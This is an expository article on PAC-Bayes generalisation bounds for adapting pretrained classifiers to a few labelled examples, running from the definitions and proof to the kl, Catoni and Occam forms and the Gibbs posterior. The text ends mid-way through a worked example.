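# PAC-Bayes bounds for adapting a learned prior to a few new examples

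## What the guarantee is about: samples, error rates, priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory, the field that studies how well a predictor learned from a sample will do on new data. Such a bound limits a predictor's error on new data by the sum of its error on the sample and a penalty for how far the learner has moved from a probability distribution fixed before seeing the sample. The learner can compute both terms. The penalty is small when the learner moves little, so the bounds suit the common practice of taking a model that others trained on a large body of data and adjusting it to a new task with a few examples.

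Suppose a wildlife survey has many photographs from automatic cameras and wants to know which ones show a fox. A biologist picks 30 at random and labels them "fox" or "no fox". A technician then adjusts a pretrained image classifier until it gets 27 of the 30 right. How many mistakes should the survey expect the classifier to make on the next thousand photographs?

The answer is probably higher than the obvious guess of one hundred, because the technician chose this version of the classifier for doing well on those same 30 photographs. Selection of this kind can make a worthless classifier look good. If 1,000 classifiers each label every photograph by coin toss, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one gets 24 or more of the 30 right, though all of them will be wrong half the time on new photographs. A valid guarantee therefore has to account for the other classifiers the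 technician could have chosen.

### Few-shot adaptation

The survey's procedure is few-shot adaptation, and the few labelled examples of the new task are its support set. With K labelled examples ("shots") for each of C classes, the support set holds n = K × C examples. *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots per class, then measures accuracy on a separate query set from the same classes. Thirty examples fit within that range, as 15 shots for each of two classes or 3 for each of ten. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) also uses 30 as its example of a small sample.

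How far the adjustment moves the model matters a good deal in practice. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) retrained all the weights of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, on support sets of 1 to 16 shots. With Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each weight's step using statistics of past gradients, final accuracy averaged 14.51% over six datasets. On three datasets, they found that Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as long as that of plain gradient descent. When they cut Adam's learning rate so that the first steps were equally long, final mean accuracy over the six datasets was 76.03%. The experiment shows how much of its pretraining a model can lose by moving too far on the evidence of a few examples, but it doesn't test a PAC-Bayes bound, and step length is not the distance those bounds use.

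### The sample and the risk

In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016), the main assumption behind the bounds is that the n examples are independent draws from a single source. The guarantee applies to future draws from the same source. Thirty frames of one fox on one night would break the assumption, and so would a move to snowy forests that the sample never covered.

A subtler problem is that a support set with a fixed number of shots per class is not a random sample of the source. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a realistic support set, retrieved at random, should follow the class frequencies of the target data. If only 2% of the photographs showed a fox, 30 random ones would contain no fox more often than not. A biologist who instead chose fifteen with a fox and fifteen without would have a more useful support set, but its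 class frequencies would no longer match the source.

A loss function scores each prediction, here with a number between 0 and 1. The simplest one gives 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Without an upper limit, one rare example with an enormous loss could dominate the average and never turn up among 30 draws. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, has no upper limit. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, limit it by setting a minimum for the probabilities that the network can output, then rescale the resulting loss to lie between 0 and 1.

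The risk of a predictor h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a new example from the source. It can't be computed because the source is unknown. The empirical risk r(h) is the average loss on the n available examples, which for the survey's classifier is 3/30 = 0.1. With the mistake-counting loss, a risk of 0.2 means 200 expected mistakes in the next thousand photographs, though the actual count would typically differ by a dozen or so by chance. A limit on the risk therefore comes close to answering the survey's question.

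### What "probably approximately correct" means

The phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC) goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains it through the case Valiant considered, in which some predictor makes no mistakes. With high probability, the risk of the learned predictor is then approximately equal to the correct value, zero. Valiant also required that a computer could find the predictor in a reasonable time. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, notes that the term has since come to cover any limit on the risk that holds with a chosen high probability.

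The learner picks the failure probability δ in advance, say 0.05. Seeger (2002) explains in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* that this is a probability over random draws of the training sample. If a thousand survey teams each drew their own 30 photographs from the same source, adjusted their own classifier and computed their own bound, on average at most 50 of the bounds would be false. Any one team's bound is either true or false, and the team cannot tell which. δ does not give the probability that a hypothesis about foxes is true or that a particular classifier is good.

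In exchange, the guarantee holds for any source. Seeger contrasts this with analyses that assume the true source belongs to a family the statistician has specified. Such analyses can describe performance closely, but they cannot guarantee it, because the source may lie outside the family.

### Two senses of "prior" and "posterior"

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes about the possible hypotheses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data) to produce the posterior, which expresses what that person should believe afterwards. PAC-Bayes researchers use the same terms but don't require the prior to express beliefs or the posterior to come from Bayes' rule.

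The PAC-Bayes prior P is a distribution over predictors that the learner fixes without using the examples on which the bound is computed. It "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs" (van Erven, 2014, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*). Guedj gives the example of a prior that favours predictors that have few non-zero parameters or need little storage. The survey could use a bell-shaped distribution over weights, centred on those of the pretrained classifier.

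The posterior Q is any distribution over predictors that the learner chooses after seeing the examples, for example one centred on the adjusted weights. The learner can choose Q by Bayes' rule, but also by ordinary training or trial and error. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, warn that the names "prior" and "posterior" can mislead for this reason, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) repeats the point.

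A Bayesian who starts from a badly mistaken prior may end up confident and wrong, but a PAC-Bayes bound computed from such a prior remains valid. As McAllester (2013) explains in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, the theory assumes no relationship between the learner's preferences and the source of the data. However, fitting the examples then requires a posterior far from the prior P, which makes the bound large, often too large to be useful.

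### A predictor drawn at random

Since Q is a distribution, the standard bound applies to a randomised predictor. The survey draws a fresh set of weights from Q to classify each new photograph, so the same photograph could receive different labels if submitted twice. The risk of this procedure, R(Q), is the average of R(h) over predictors h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk, r(Q), is the same average of r(h).

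Few people deploy a classifier this way; most would use the weights at the centre of Q. The bound covers neither that single classifier nor a majority vote among many draws. The randomised predictor and the network at the centre of Q may perform similarly, though. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained small networks on four datasets and found no significant difference in test error between the two.

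### Measuring the move from P to Q

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. Draw a predictor from Q, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under Q and its probability under P, and average over draws:

KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of ln(Q/P)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise.

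Suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If we swap the coins, so that Q is fair and P is biased, KL(Q‖P) becomes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. Most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the one stated below, use KL(Q‖P), with the average taken under the posterior Q.

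The asymmetry is extreme when one coin is two-headed. If P is fair and Q always lands heads, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If P always lands heads and Q is fair, Q gives probability one half to tails, while P gives it zero. The ratio inside the logarithm then has a zero denominator, so the divergence is infinite. A learner can therefore concentrate Q on part of what the prior allowed and keep the divergence finite, but the divergence becomes infinite if Q gives positive probability to predictors that the prior ruled out.

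When Q puts all its weight on a single predictor h, the divergence reduces to ln(1/P(h)), as van Erven shows. Suppose the technician had only 1,000 candidate classifiers to choose from. Under a prior that gave them equal weight, the divergence for any one choice would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A prior that gave half its weight to the classifier eventually chosen would reduce the divergence to 0.69 nats. The formula also explains why the randomness is hard to avoid in neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so a bell-shaped prior gives probability zero to any exact setting of them, and a posterior concentrated on one setting would have infinite divergence.

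The divergence depends only on the two distributions, not on how the weights are parameterized. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that applying the same invertible transformation to P and Q leaves the divergence unchanged.

### The bound and its three parts

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

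The risk of the randomised predictor is at most its empirical risk r(Q), which measures how well it fits the sample, plus a complexity term that grows with the distance from the prior and shrinks as examples accumulate. The complexity term is the square root of (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n). Here KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. The logarithm grows with the confidence required and remains even when the posterior equals the prior.

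The bound is useful because it holds for every posterior at once. The learner may look at the examples, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, and the guarantee still holds. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) explains that this works because a guarantee for the fixed prior extends to all other randomised predictors, with a penalty for changing distribution.

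For the survey, n = 30 and δ = 0.05, so the logarithm is about 5.4. If the technician's posterior lies 5 nats from the prior and has an empirical risk of 0.1, the complexity term is √(10.4/60), about 0.42, and the bound is 0.52. The value of a valid bound, computed for an actual trained predictor, is called a certificate. Under this certificate, the expected number of mistakes in the next thousand photographs is at most about 520.

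A certificate of 1 or more is vacuous, because no predictor's risk can exceed 1. With 30 examples and a perfect fit, the certificate becomes vacuous once the posterior is about 55 nats from the prior. The survey's 0.52 is not vacuous by this definition, but it is slightly worse than the error rate of a coin toss, and some researchers prefer chance-level error as the threshold. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reserve the stricter term "tight" for certificates of the same order of magnitude as the best test errors reported for a dataset.

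Even if the survey's posterior had equalled its prior, with a KL divergence of zero nats, the complexity term would still have been 0.30, so a predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1 could not have got a certificate below 0.40 from this formula. The term is this large mostly because there are only 30 examples, and partly because Foong and colleagues obtain the square-root form by loosening a sharper bound.

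### Where the theory came from

The first results appeared at the Conference on Computational Learning Theory. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) applied Valiant's style of guarantee to a Bayesian method. Shawe-Taylor's *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* later described the 1997 bound as depending on the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of predictors that agree with every example.

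David McAllester proved the first theorems with a general prior. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) covers single predictors chosen from a countable list, and also random draws from a subset of predictors in proportion to their prior weights. The journal version, which has the same title (McAllester, 1999), states the aim of combining an informative prior with a guarantee for every source of independent data. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the theorems to arbitrary posteriors, with the KL divergence as the penalty. In the revised form published in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003), the quantity under the root is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1). For the survey's 30 photographs, this would give a complexity term of 0.38 when the KL divergence is zero. The present version, which uses a 2004 refinement by Andreas Maurer,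 gives 0.30.

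## How the bound is proved and why it charges for distance from the prior

The bound in the previous section holds for every posterior at once, so the learner may choose the posterior after seeing the sample. Adding up each candidate's chance of failure would not prove this, because the sum is useless when the candidates form a continuum, as network weights do. PAC-Bayes proofs instead use probability only once, on an average over the prior. They then extend the result to every posterior with a deterministic inequality, which introduces the KL divergence.

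Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, turned this argument into one general theorem that includes the PAC-Bayes bounds of the time as special cases. Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*, simplified the proof to four successive inequalities. The steps below follow Foong and colleagues, in a slightly different order.

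The general theorem leaves open how to measure the gap between an empirical risk r and a risk R. Any convex function Δ(r, R) will do, meaning one whose value at an average of several points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The most useful choice is

kl(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

This is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coin flips, one landing heads with probability r and the other with probability R. The lowercase letters distinguish it from KL(Q‖P), which compares distributions over predictors.

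### One predictor, fixed in advance

If a predictor h is chosen before the sample is drawn, as the survey's pretrained classifier is before any adjustment, the number of mistakes it makes on n examples behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin with bias R(h). To show that large gaps between the observed error rate r(h) and the true error rate R(h) are rare, the proof uses the exponential moment, which is the average of e^(nΔ(r(h), R(h))) over all samples the source could have produced. The exponential gives large gaps so much weight that the average can be small only if they almost never happen.

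With Δ = kl, we can work out this average for the mistake-counting loss. The probability of k mistakes is C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of n. The exponential for k mistakes is (k/nR)^k × ((n − k)/(n(1 − R)))^(n−k). When we multiply the two, R cancels, and the exponential moment becomes

Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n

The unknown risk no longer appears, so the sum depends only on n. Each of its n + 1 terms is the probability of getting exactly k heads in n flips of a coin with bias k/n, so the sum is at most n + 1. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the sum lies between √n and 2√n. For n = 100, the sum is about 13.2 and Maurer's upper limit is 20.

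The same limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Maurer showed that replacing each loss with a random value of 0 or 1 that has the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function of the losses.

### Averaging over the prior

Now draw h at random from the prior P. If P was fixed before the sample arrived, the average over samples and the average over predictors can trade places:

E_S E_P [e^(n kl(r(h), R(h)))] = E_P E_S [e^(n kl(r(h), R(h)))] ≤ 2√n

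Here E_S is the average over samples, and E_P is the average over predictors drawn from P. On the right-hand side, each predictor stays fixed while the sample varies, so the result for a single predictor applies.

The exchange is the step that requires P to be independent of the sample. Suppose someone looks at how the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers labelled the 30 photographs and puts the whole "prior" on the one with the best score. In more than half of samples, that classifier gets at least 24 photographs right, although its true risk is 0.5. The exponential is then above 320, so its average over samples exceeds 160, whereas the limit for n = 30 is about 11. A posterior equal to this false prior would have zero KL divergence from it. With δ = 0.05, the finished bound (in the kl form derived below) would then wrongly put the risk at 0.49 or less in more than half of samples, when it should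 fail in at most one in twenty. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) justifies the 2√n limit on the grounds that the prior is "data-free".

The next step is Markov's inequality. If a non-negative quantity has average m, it exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, therefore,

E_P [e^(n kl(r(h), R(h)))] ≤ 2√n/δ

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 400. This is the only step where the proof can fail, and it concerns a single number that is computed from the prior and the sample and doesn't depend on any posterior. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof.

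### From the prior to every posterior

The result so far concerns predictors drawn from P, but the learner wants to use predictors drawn from Q. The change-of-measure inequality, which goes back to work by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in 1975, connects the two. For any function φ of the predictor and any Q,

E_Q [φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P [e^φ(h)]

The proof takes one line. Since KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q,

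E_Q [φ] − KL(Q‖P) = E_Q [ln(e^φ × P/Q)] ≤ ln E_Q [e^φ × P/Q] ≤ ln E_P [e^φ]

The middle inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the last expression, weighting by P/Q turns an average under Q into an average under P.

Suppose P gives equal weight to 1,000 classifiers, and φ is 10 for one of them and 0 for the rest. The prior average of e^φ is about 23, and its logarithm is 3.1. If Q puts all its weight on the classifier with φ = 10, its average of φ is 10, and KL(Q‖P) = ln 1,000 = 6.9. The right-hand side is 10.04, so the inequality is nearly tight.

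The proof applies the inequality with φ(h) = n kl(r(h), R(h)). This step involves no probability, so once the sample satisfies the limit from Markov's inequality, the result holds for every Q, including one that the learner finds by minimising the bound itself. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the change of measure as a replacement for the union bound, which adds up separate chances of failure.

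This is also where the penalty for distance from the prior comes from. Some predictors look much better on the sample than they really are. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the prior average of the exponential is at most 400, so predictors with an exponential of 400 × e^5 or more hold at most e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the prior's probability. A posterior confined to these misleading predictors must therefore be at least 5 nats from the prior. The learner cannot tell from the sample which predictors are misleading, so the bound adds the same penalty for moving the same distance towards predictors that really are good.

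### The general theorem

The last step uses Jensen's inequality again. The risks r(Q) and R(Q) are averages over predictors drawn from Q, and Δ is convex, so Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) is at most the average of Δ(r(h), R(h)) under Q. Together the steps give the general theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ)] / n

where M is the largest exponential moment that any value of the risk can produce for the chosen Δ.

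With Δ = kl and M = 2√n this is the **kl form**, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger first proved in 2001 with a slightly larger logarithmic term:

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

The limit on the risk is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. A short program can search for it, because kl increases as R rises above r.

Maurer reduced the logarithm from ln(2n/δ) to ln(2√n/δ) and divided by n instead of n − 1. He called the gain unspectacular, but it looks larger when expressed as confidence. With 10,000 examples, a bound that used to fail with probability at most 1/100 now fails with probability below 1/10,000.

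Pinsker's inequality, kl(r, R) ≥ 2(R − r)², turns the kl form into the **square-root form** from the previous section, whose complexity term is the square root of half the kl form's right-hand side. The square-root form is easier to read but looser when the empirical risk is low, because Pinsker's inequality allows for as much noise at every error rate as in a fair coin toss. The results of a predictor that errs 5% of the time vary much less than those of one that errs half the time.

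### A worked example

Let n = 100, r(Q) = 0.05, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(20/0.05) = ln 400 = 5.99, so the numerator is 5 + 5.99 = 10.99.

In the square-root form, the complexity term is √(10.99/200) = 0.234, and the bound is 0.284.

In the kl form, the certificate is the largest R for which kl(0.05, R) ≤ 10.99/100 = 0.110. The left side is 0.094 at R = 0.20 and 0.113 at R = 0.22, and the solution is R = 0.217. Skipping Pinsker's inequality has lowered the certificate from 28% to 22%, with the predictor and prior unchanged. For the survey, with 30 photographs, an empirical risk of 0.1 and a distance of 5 nats from the prior, the same change lowers the certificate from 0.52 to 0.49.

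Researchers have looked for formulas that can be written out like the square-root form but stay closer to the kl form. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, derived one of the simplest. If c stands for [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n, then

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + c + √(2 r(Q) c)

When the predictor makes no mistakes on the sample, only c remains. If the divergence stays fixed, c shrinks as 1/n, while the complexity term of the square-root form shrinks only as 1/√n. One of the two bounds in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) comes from a different lower bound on kl, but solving it for R(Q) gives the same formula. The paper also finds that the square-root form is the closer approximation when the empirical risk is large.

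### Catoni's form

Olivier Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) contains a bound with an adjustable parameter λ > 0. It follows from the general theorem with

Δ(r, R) = −ln(1 − R(1 − e^(−λ/n))) − λr/n

For the mistake-counting loss, the exponential moment of this function is exactly 1, so the term with √n disappears. The result is

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−(λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ/n))

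The learner has to choose λ before seeing the sample. In the worked example, the bound is 0.86 with λ = 10, 0.25 with λ = 50, 0.185 with λ = 150, and 0.25 again with λ = 400. Someone who tried all four and reported the smallest bound would no longer have a valid guarantee at δ = 0.05. To keep the guarantee, they could divide δ equally among the values they plan to try. With ten values, this adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the numerator.

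Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved a version that holds for all λ at once, with ln(1/δ) increased to ln(2√n/δ). Minimising it over λ gives exactly the same number as the kl form, 0.217 in the example. They also note that 2 + √(2n) can replace 2√n, which lowers the result to 0.214. The version with λ is useful mainly because it depends on the posterior only through λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so the posterior that minimises the bound is easy to find.

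The table gives each form's value for n = 100, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and δ = 0.05, at three levels of empirical risk.

| Form | r(Q) = 0 | r(Q) = 0.05 | r(Q) = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.234 | 0.284 | 0.534 |
| r + c + √(2rc) | 0.110 | 0.265 | 0.667 |
| kl | 0.104 | 0.217 | 0.532 |
| Catoni, λ = 100 fixed in advance | 0.122 | 0.193 | 0.500 |

Catoni's form can be tighter than the kl form because it lacks the √n term. According to Foong and colleagues, whether the kl form needs that term has been an open question since Langford's 2002 thesis. Maurer constructed a posterior for which the other steps in his proof lose little, and concluded that removing the term would take a completely different argument.

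All these forms assume that n was fixed in advance. A biologist who keeps labelling photographs until the certificate looks good breaks that assumption. Replacing 2√n with √(π(n + 1)) in the kl form makes the bound hold for every sample size simultaneously, a result that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Kyoungseok Jang and others. For n = 100 the new term is 17.8, slightly less than Maurer's 20. Such proofs use Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of samples.

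### A single predictor from a list

If the set of predictors is countable, the posterior can put all its weight on a single predictor h. KL(Q‖P) is then ln(1/P(h)), and r(Q) and R(Q) are the risks of h. The certificate therefore applies to the predictor the learner will deploy, with no random draws.

The resulting guarantee is nearly the same as the older Occam bound, which has a simpler proof. Give each predictor h on the list its own failure probability, P(h) × δ. These add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor satisfies

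kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

The Occam bound is named after Occam's razor because a prior that favours simple predictors gives them a smaller penalty. The kl form has an additional ln(2√n) term. In the worked example, a divergence of 5 nats corresponds to choosing one of about 148 equally weighted predictors, and the Occam bound is 0.185, compared with 0.217 for the kl form. The kl form is therefore slightly worse in this simplest case, but it is more general. It allows Q to spread over many predictors that do about equally well, which lowers the divergence and makes the bound usable when there is no list of predictors to choose from.

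A computer stores weights with finite precision, so even a neural network can be treated as one item in a finite list. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use this approach for models that check whether another model's answers are safe. Their prior gives more weight to adjustments that take fewer bits to describe. One of their compressed formats needs 80 bits before any further compression. Their formula adds 11 bits to record the length of the description, so the divergence is at most 91 × ln 2, or about 63 nats. They compute the certificate with the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ.

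### Losses without an upper limit

The argument for a single predictor relied on losses between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a predictor could have a loss of 10,000 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its risk would be 1, but 99% of samples of 100 examples would have an empirical risk of zero. No formula based only on the empirical risk can bound the risk for every source of this kind, so the learner has to change the loss or assume something about the source.

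The simplest remedy is to clip and rescale the loss, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. With a minimum probability of 0.01, the loss cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.6, so the learner divides it by 4.6 before applying the bound. Converting back to the original scale multiplies the complexity term by 4.6. In the worked example, the complexity term in the square-root form would grow from 0.234 to 1.08, which is more than the cross-entropy of a model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question (0.69). Lowering the minimum probability to 0.0001 would distort the loss less but increase the term to 2.16.

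A related method, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute to a 2006 work by Pierre Alquier, keeps the original loss but splits it at some level a. An ordinary bound covers the part up to a, and a separate assumption limits the average of the part above a.

Other bounds assume that very large losses are rare. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if it strays from its mean no more than a normal distribution with variance σ² would. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that, as long as KL(Q‖P) is at most n, the complexity term is then

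√[ 2σ² (KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ)) / n ]

For losses between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, and the formula becomes the square-root form with a slightly larger logarithm. The theorem also covers losses with somewhat heavier tails, where the penalty combines this square root with a term proportional to 1/n. The negative log-likelihood used in Bayesian statistics has no upper limit, so *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* gives a theorem for one such class of losses, called sub-gamma.

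The proof for these losses first gives a bound with a parameter λ that the learner must fix before seeing the data, but the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), which is known only afterwards. Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021) chose λ after seeing the data without accounting for that choice in the bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this error by rounding the divergence up to a whole number between 1 and n, since the best λ for each whole number is known in advance. Covering all n numbers adds ln n to the numerator and the rounding adds at most 1, which together give the en in the formula.

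A bound can still be proved if we assume only that the average squared loss has a known upper limit, but the guarantee is much weaker for small samples. In the bound that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give for this case, the logarithm alone is about 20 nats when n = 100 and δ = 0.05, compared with 6 nats in the kl form.

Assumptions about tails also weaken the main attraction of PAC-Bayes bounds, that they hold for any source. We cannot confirm from a hundred examples that losses of 10,000 never occur. For a classifier adapted with a few examples, certifying the error rate or a clipped loss is usually safer than relying on a tail condition.

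### Is the KL divergence the best choice?

The KL divergence enters the proof only through the change-of-measure inequality, so using a different one would produce a bound with a different penalty. This could help when an algorithm does well on new data but its KL divergence is so large that the bound is vacuous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite several papers describing such problems.

Bégin and colleagues derived bounds with Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives bounds with Rényi, Hellinger and χ² divergences, and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) adds one with a "power divergence". A new divergence does not by itself make a bound smaller. The χ² divergence, for instance, is never less than the KL divergence,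 and one well-known χ² bound for heavy-tailed losses grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, that means a factor of 20 where the usual bounds have a term of about 3.

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, were the first to prove a high-probability bound with a divergence that is never worse than the KL divergence, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and is sometimes much better. They call it the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning inspired it. If x = Q/P − 1 is the relative change in a predictor's probability, the divergence is the average under P of

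|x| √ln(1 + c²x²)

where c depends on n and δ. Roughly speaking, this replaces √KL(Q‖P) in the bound with √(KL(Q‖P) × TV). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set of predictors. It never exceeds 1, so the product is never larger than the KL divergence.

The gain is large when the posterior agrees with the prior almost everywhere but occasionally draws something very different. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is a bell curve. The posterior draws from the same curve with probability 1 − p and from a curve 1/p times as wide with probability p. For p = 0.001, the KL divergence is at least 498 nats, but multiplying it by TV gives at most 0.5. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is at most about 0.08 in the paper's bound and at least 0.16 in the square-root form.

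Adapting a model to a few examples is different because it usually moves the whole posterior. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of equal width with a KL divergence of 5 nats, TV is already 0.89, and multiplying by it reduces the square root by only 6%. The new bound also has larger constants. Even if the posterior equals the prior, its complexity term is 0.46 for n = 100 and 0.82 for n = 30, compared with 0.17 and 0.30 in the square-root form. Kuzborskij and colleagues show that the KL divergence is not the best possible penalty in general, but leave open what the best one would be. Their bound doesn't improve certificates for small samples.

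Another approach keeps the KL divergence but measures it between functions instead of weights. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged. A posterior that differs from the prior only by such changes can have a large divergence in weight space, although its predictions are the same. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) shows that treating equivalent weights as one point never increases the divergence and often reduces it. But the new divergence may be much harder to compute than the KL divergence between two bell curves, which has a simple formula.

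*Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the least average cost of moving probability to turn P into Q. The user chooses the cost of moving from one predictor to another. The average remains finite when P and Q do not overlap, so the bound could in principle cover a single network with continuous weights, for which the KL divergence from a bell-shaped prior is infinite.

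In exchange, their proof requires predictors that are close together to have similar gaps between risk and empirical risk. The user has to prove this for each problem and each choice of cost. The complexity term vanishes as n grows only if the permitted difference between gaps also shrinks. Beck and colleagues establish the condition for linear regression with bounded weights and data, where the constant limiting this difference falls in proportion to 1/n. For classifiers judged by their mistakes, ordinary distance between weights does not satisfy the condition, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip a prediction. Beck and colleagues also derive bounds with Wasserstein distances, which set the cost by a power of the distance between predictors, and with the total variation distance. For total variation, they control the constant with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension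 or Rademacher complexity, which measure how flexible the set of predictors is. Bounds based on these quantities are usually vacuous for large neural networks, which is one reason researchers turned to PAC-Bayes bounds.

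## The posterior the bound favours, and how strongly it stays near the prior

In Catoni's form of the bound, with λ fixed in advance, finding the posterior with the smallest bound means minimising

r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ

A small λ makes distance from the prior expensive and a large λ makes it cheap.

### The Gibbs posterior

The solution is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each predictor's prior probability by a factor that falls exponentially with its empirical risk:

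Q_λ(h) = P(h) e^(−λ r(h)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(−λ r(h)) under the prior. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof compares an arbitrary posterior Q with Q_λ. By the definition of Q_λ, ln(Q/Q_λ) equals ln(Q/P) + λ r(h) + ln Z. Averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) + λ r(Q) + ln Z

The left side is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q_λ. Since ln Z doesn't depend on Q, the Gibbs posterior is the only minimiser of λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P). Both Alquier and *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* use this identity, which also yields the change-of-measure inequality behind the bound.

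The minimum of λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is −ln Z, and any other posterior Q gives a value larger by exactly KL(Q‖Q_λ). *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses −ln Z as a computable stand-in for the sum of the two terms.

The Gibbs posterior is named after the Gibbs measure in statistical mechanics, which describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Empirical risk corresponds to energy, and λ to the inverse of the temperature. At λ = 0 the posterior equals the prior. As λ grows, the posterior concentrates on the predictors with the fewest mistakes, and *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) shows that the posterior's empirical risk never rises. No other posterior at the same distance from the prior, or closer, has a lower empirical risk.

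### Three predictors and ten examples

Suppose the wildlife survey has three candidate classifiers and ten labelled photographs. The prior gives the classifiers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. They misclassify four, two and none of the photographs, so their empirical risks are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

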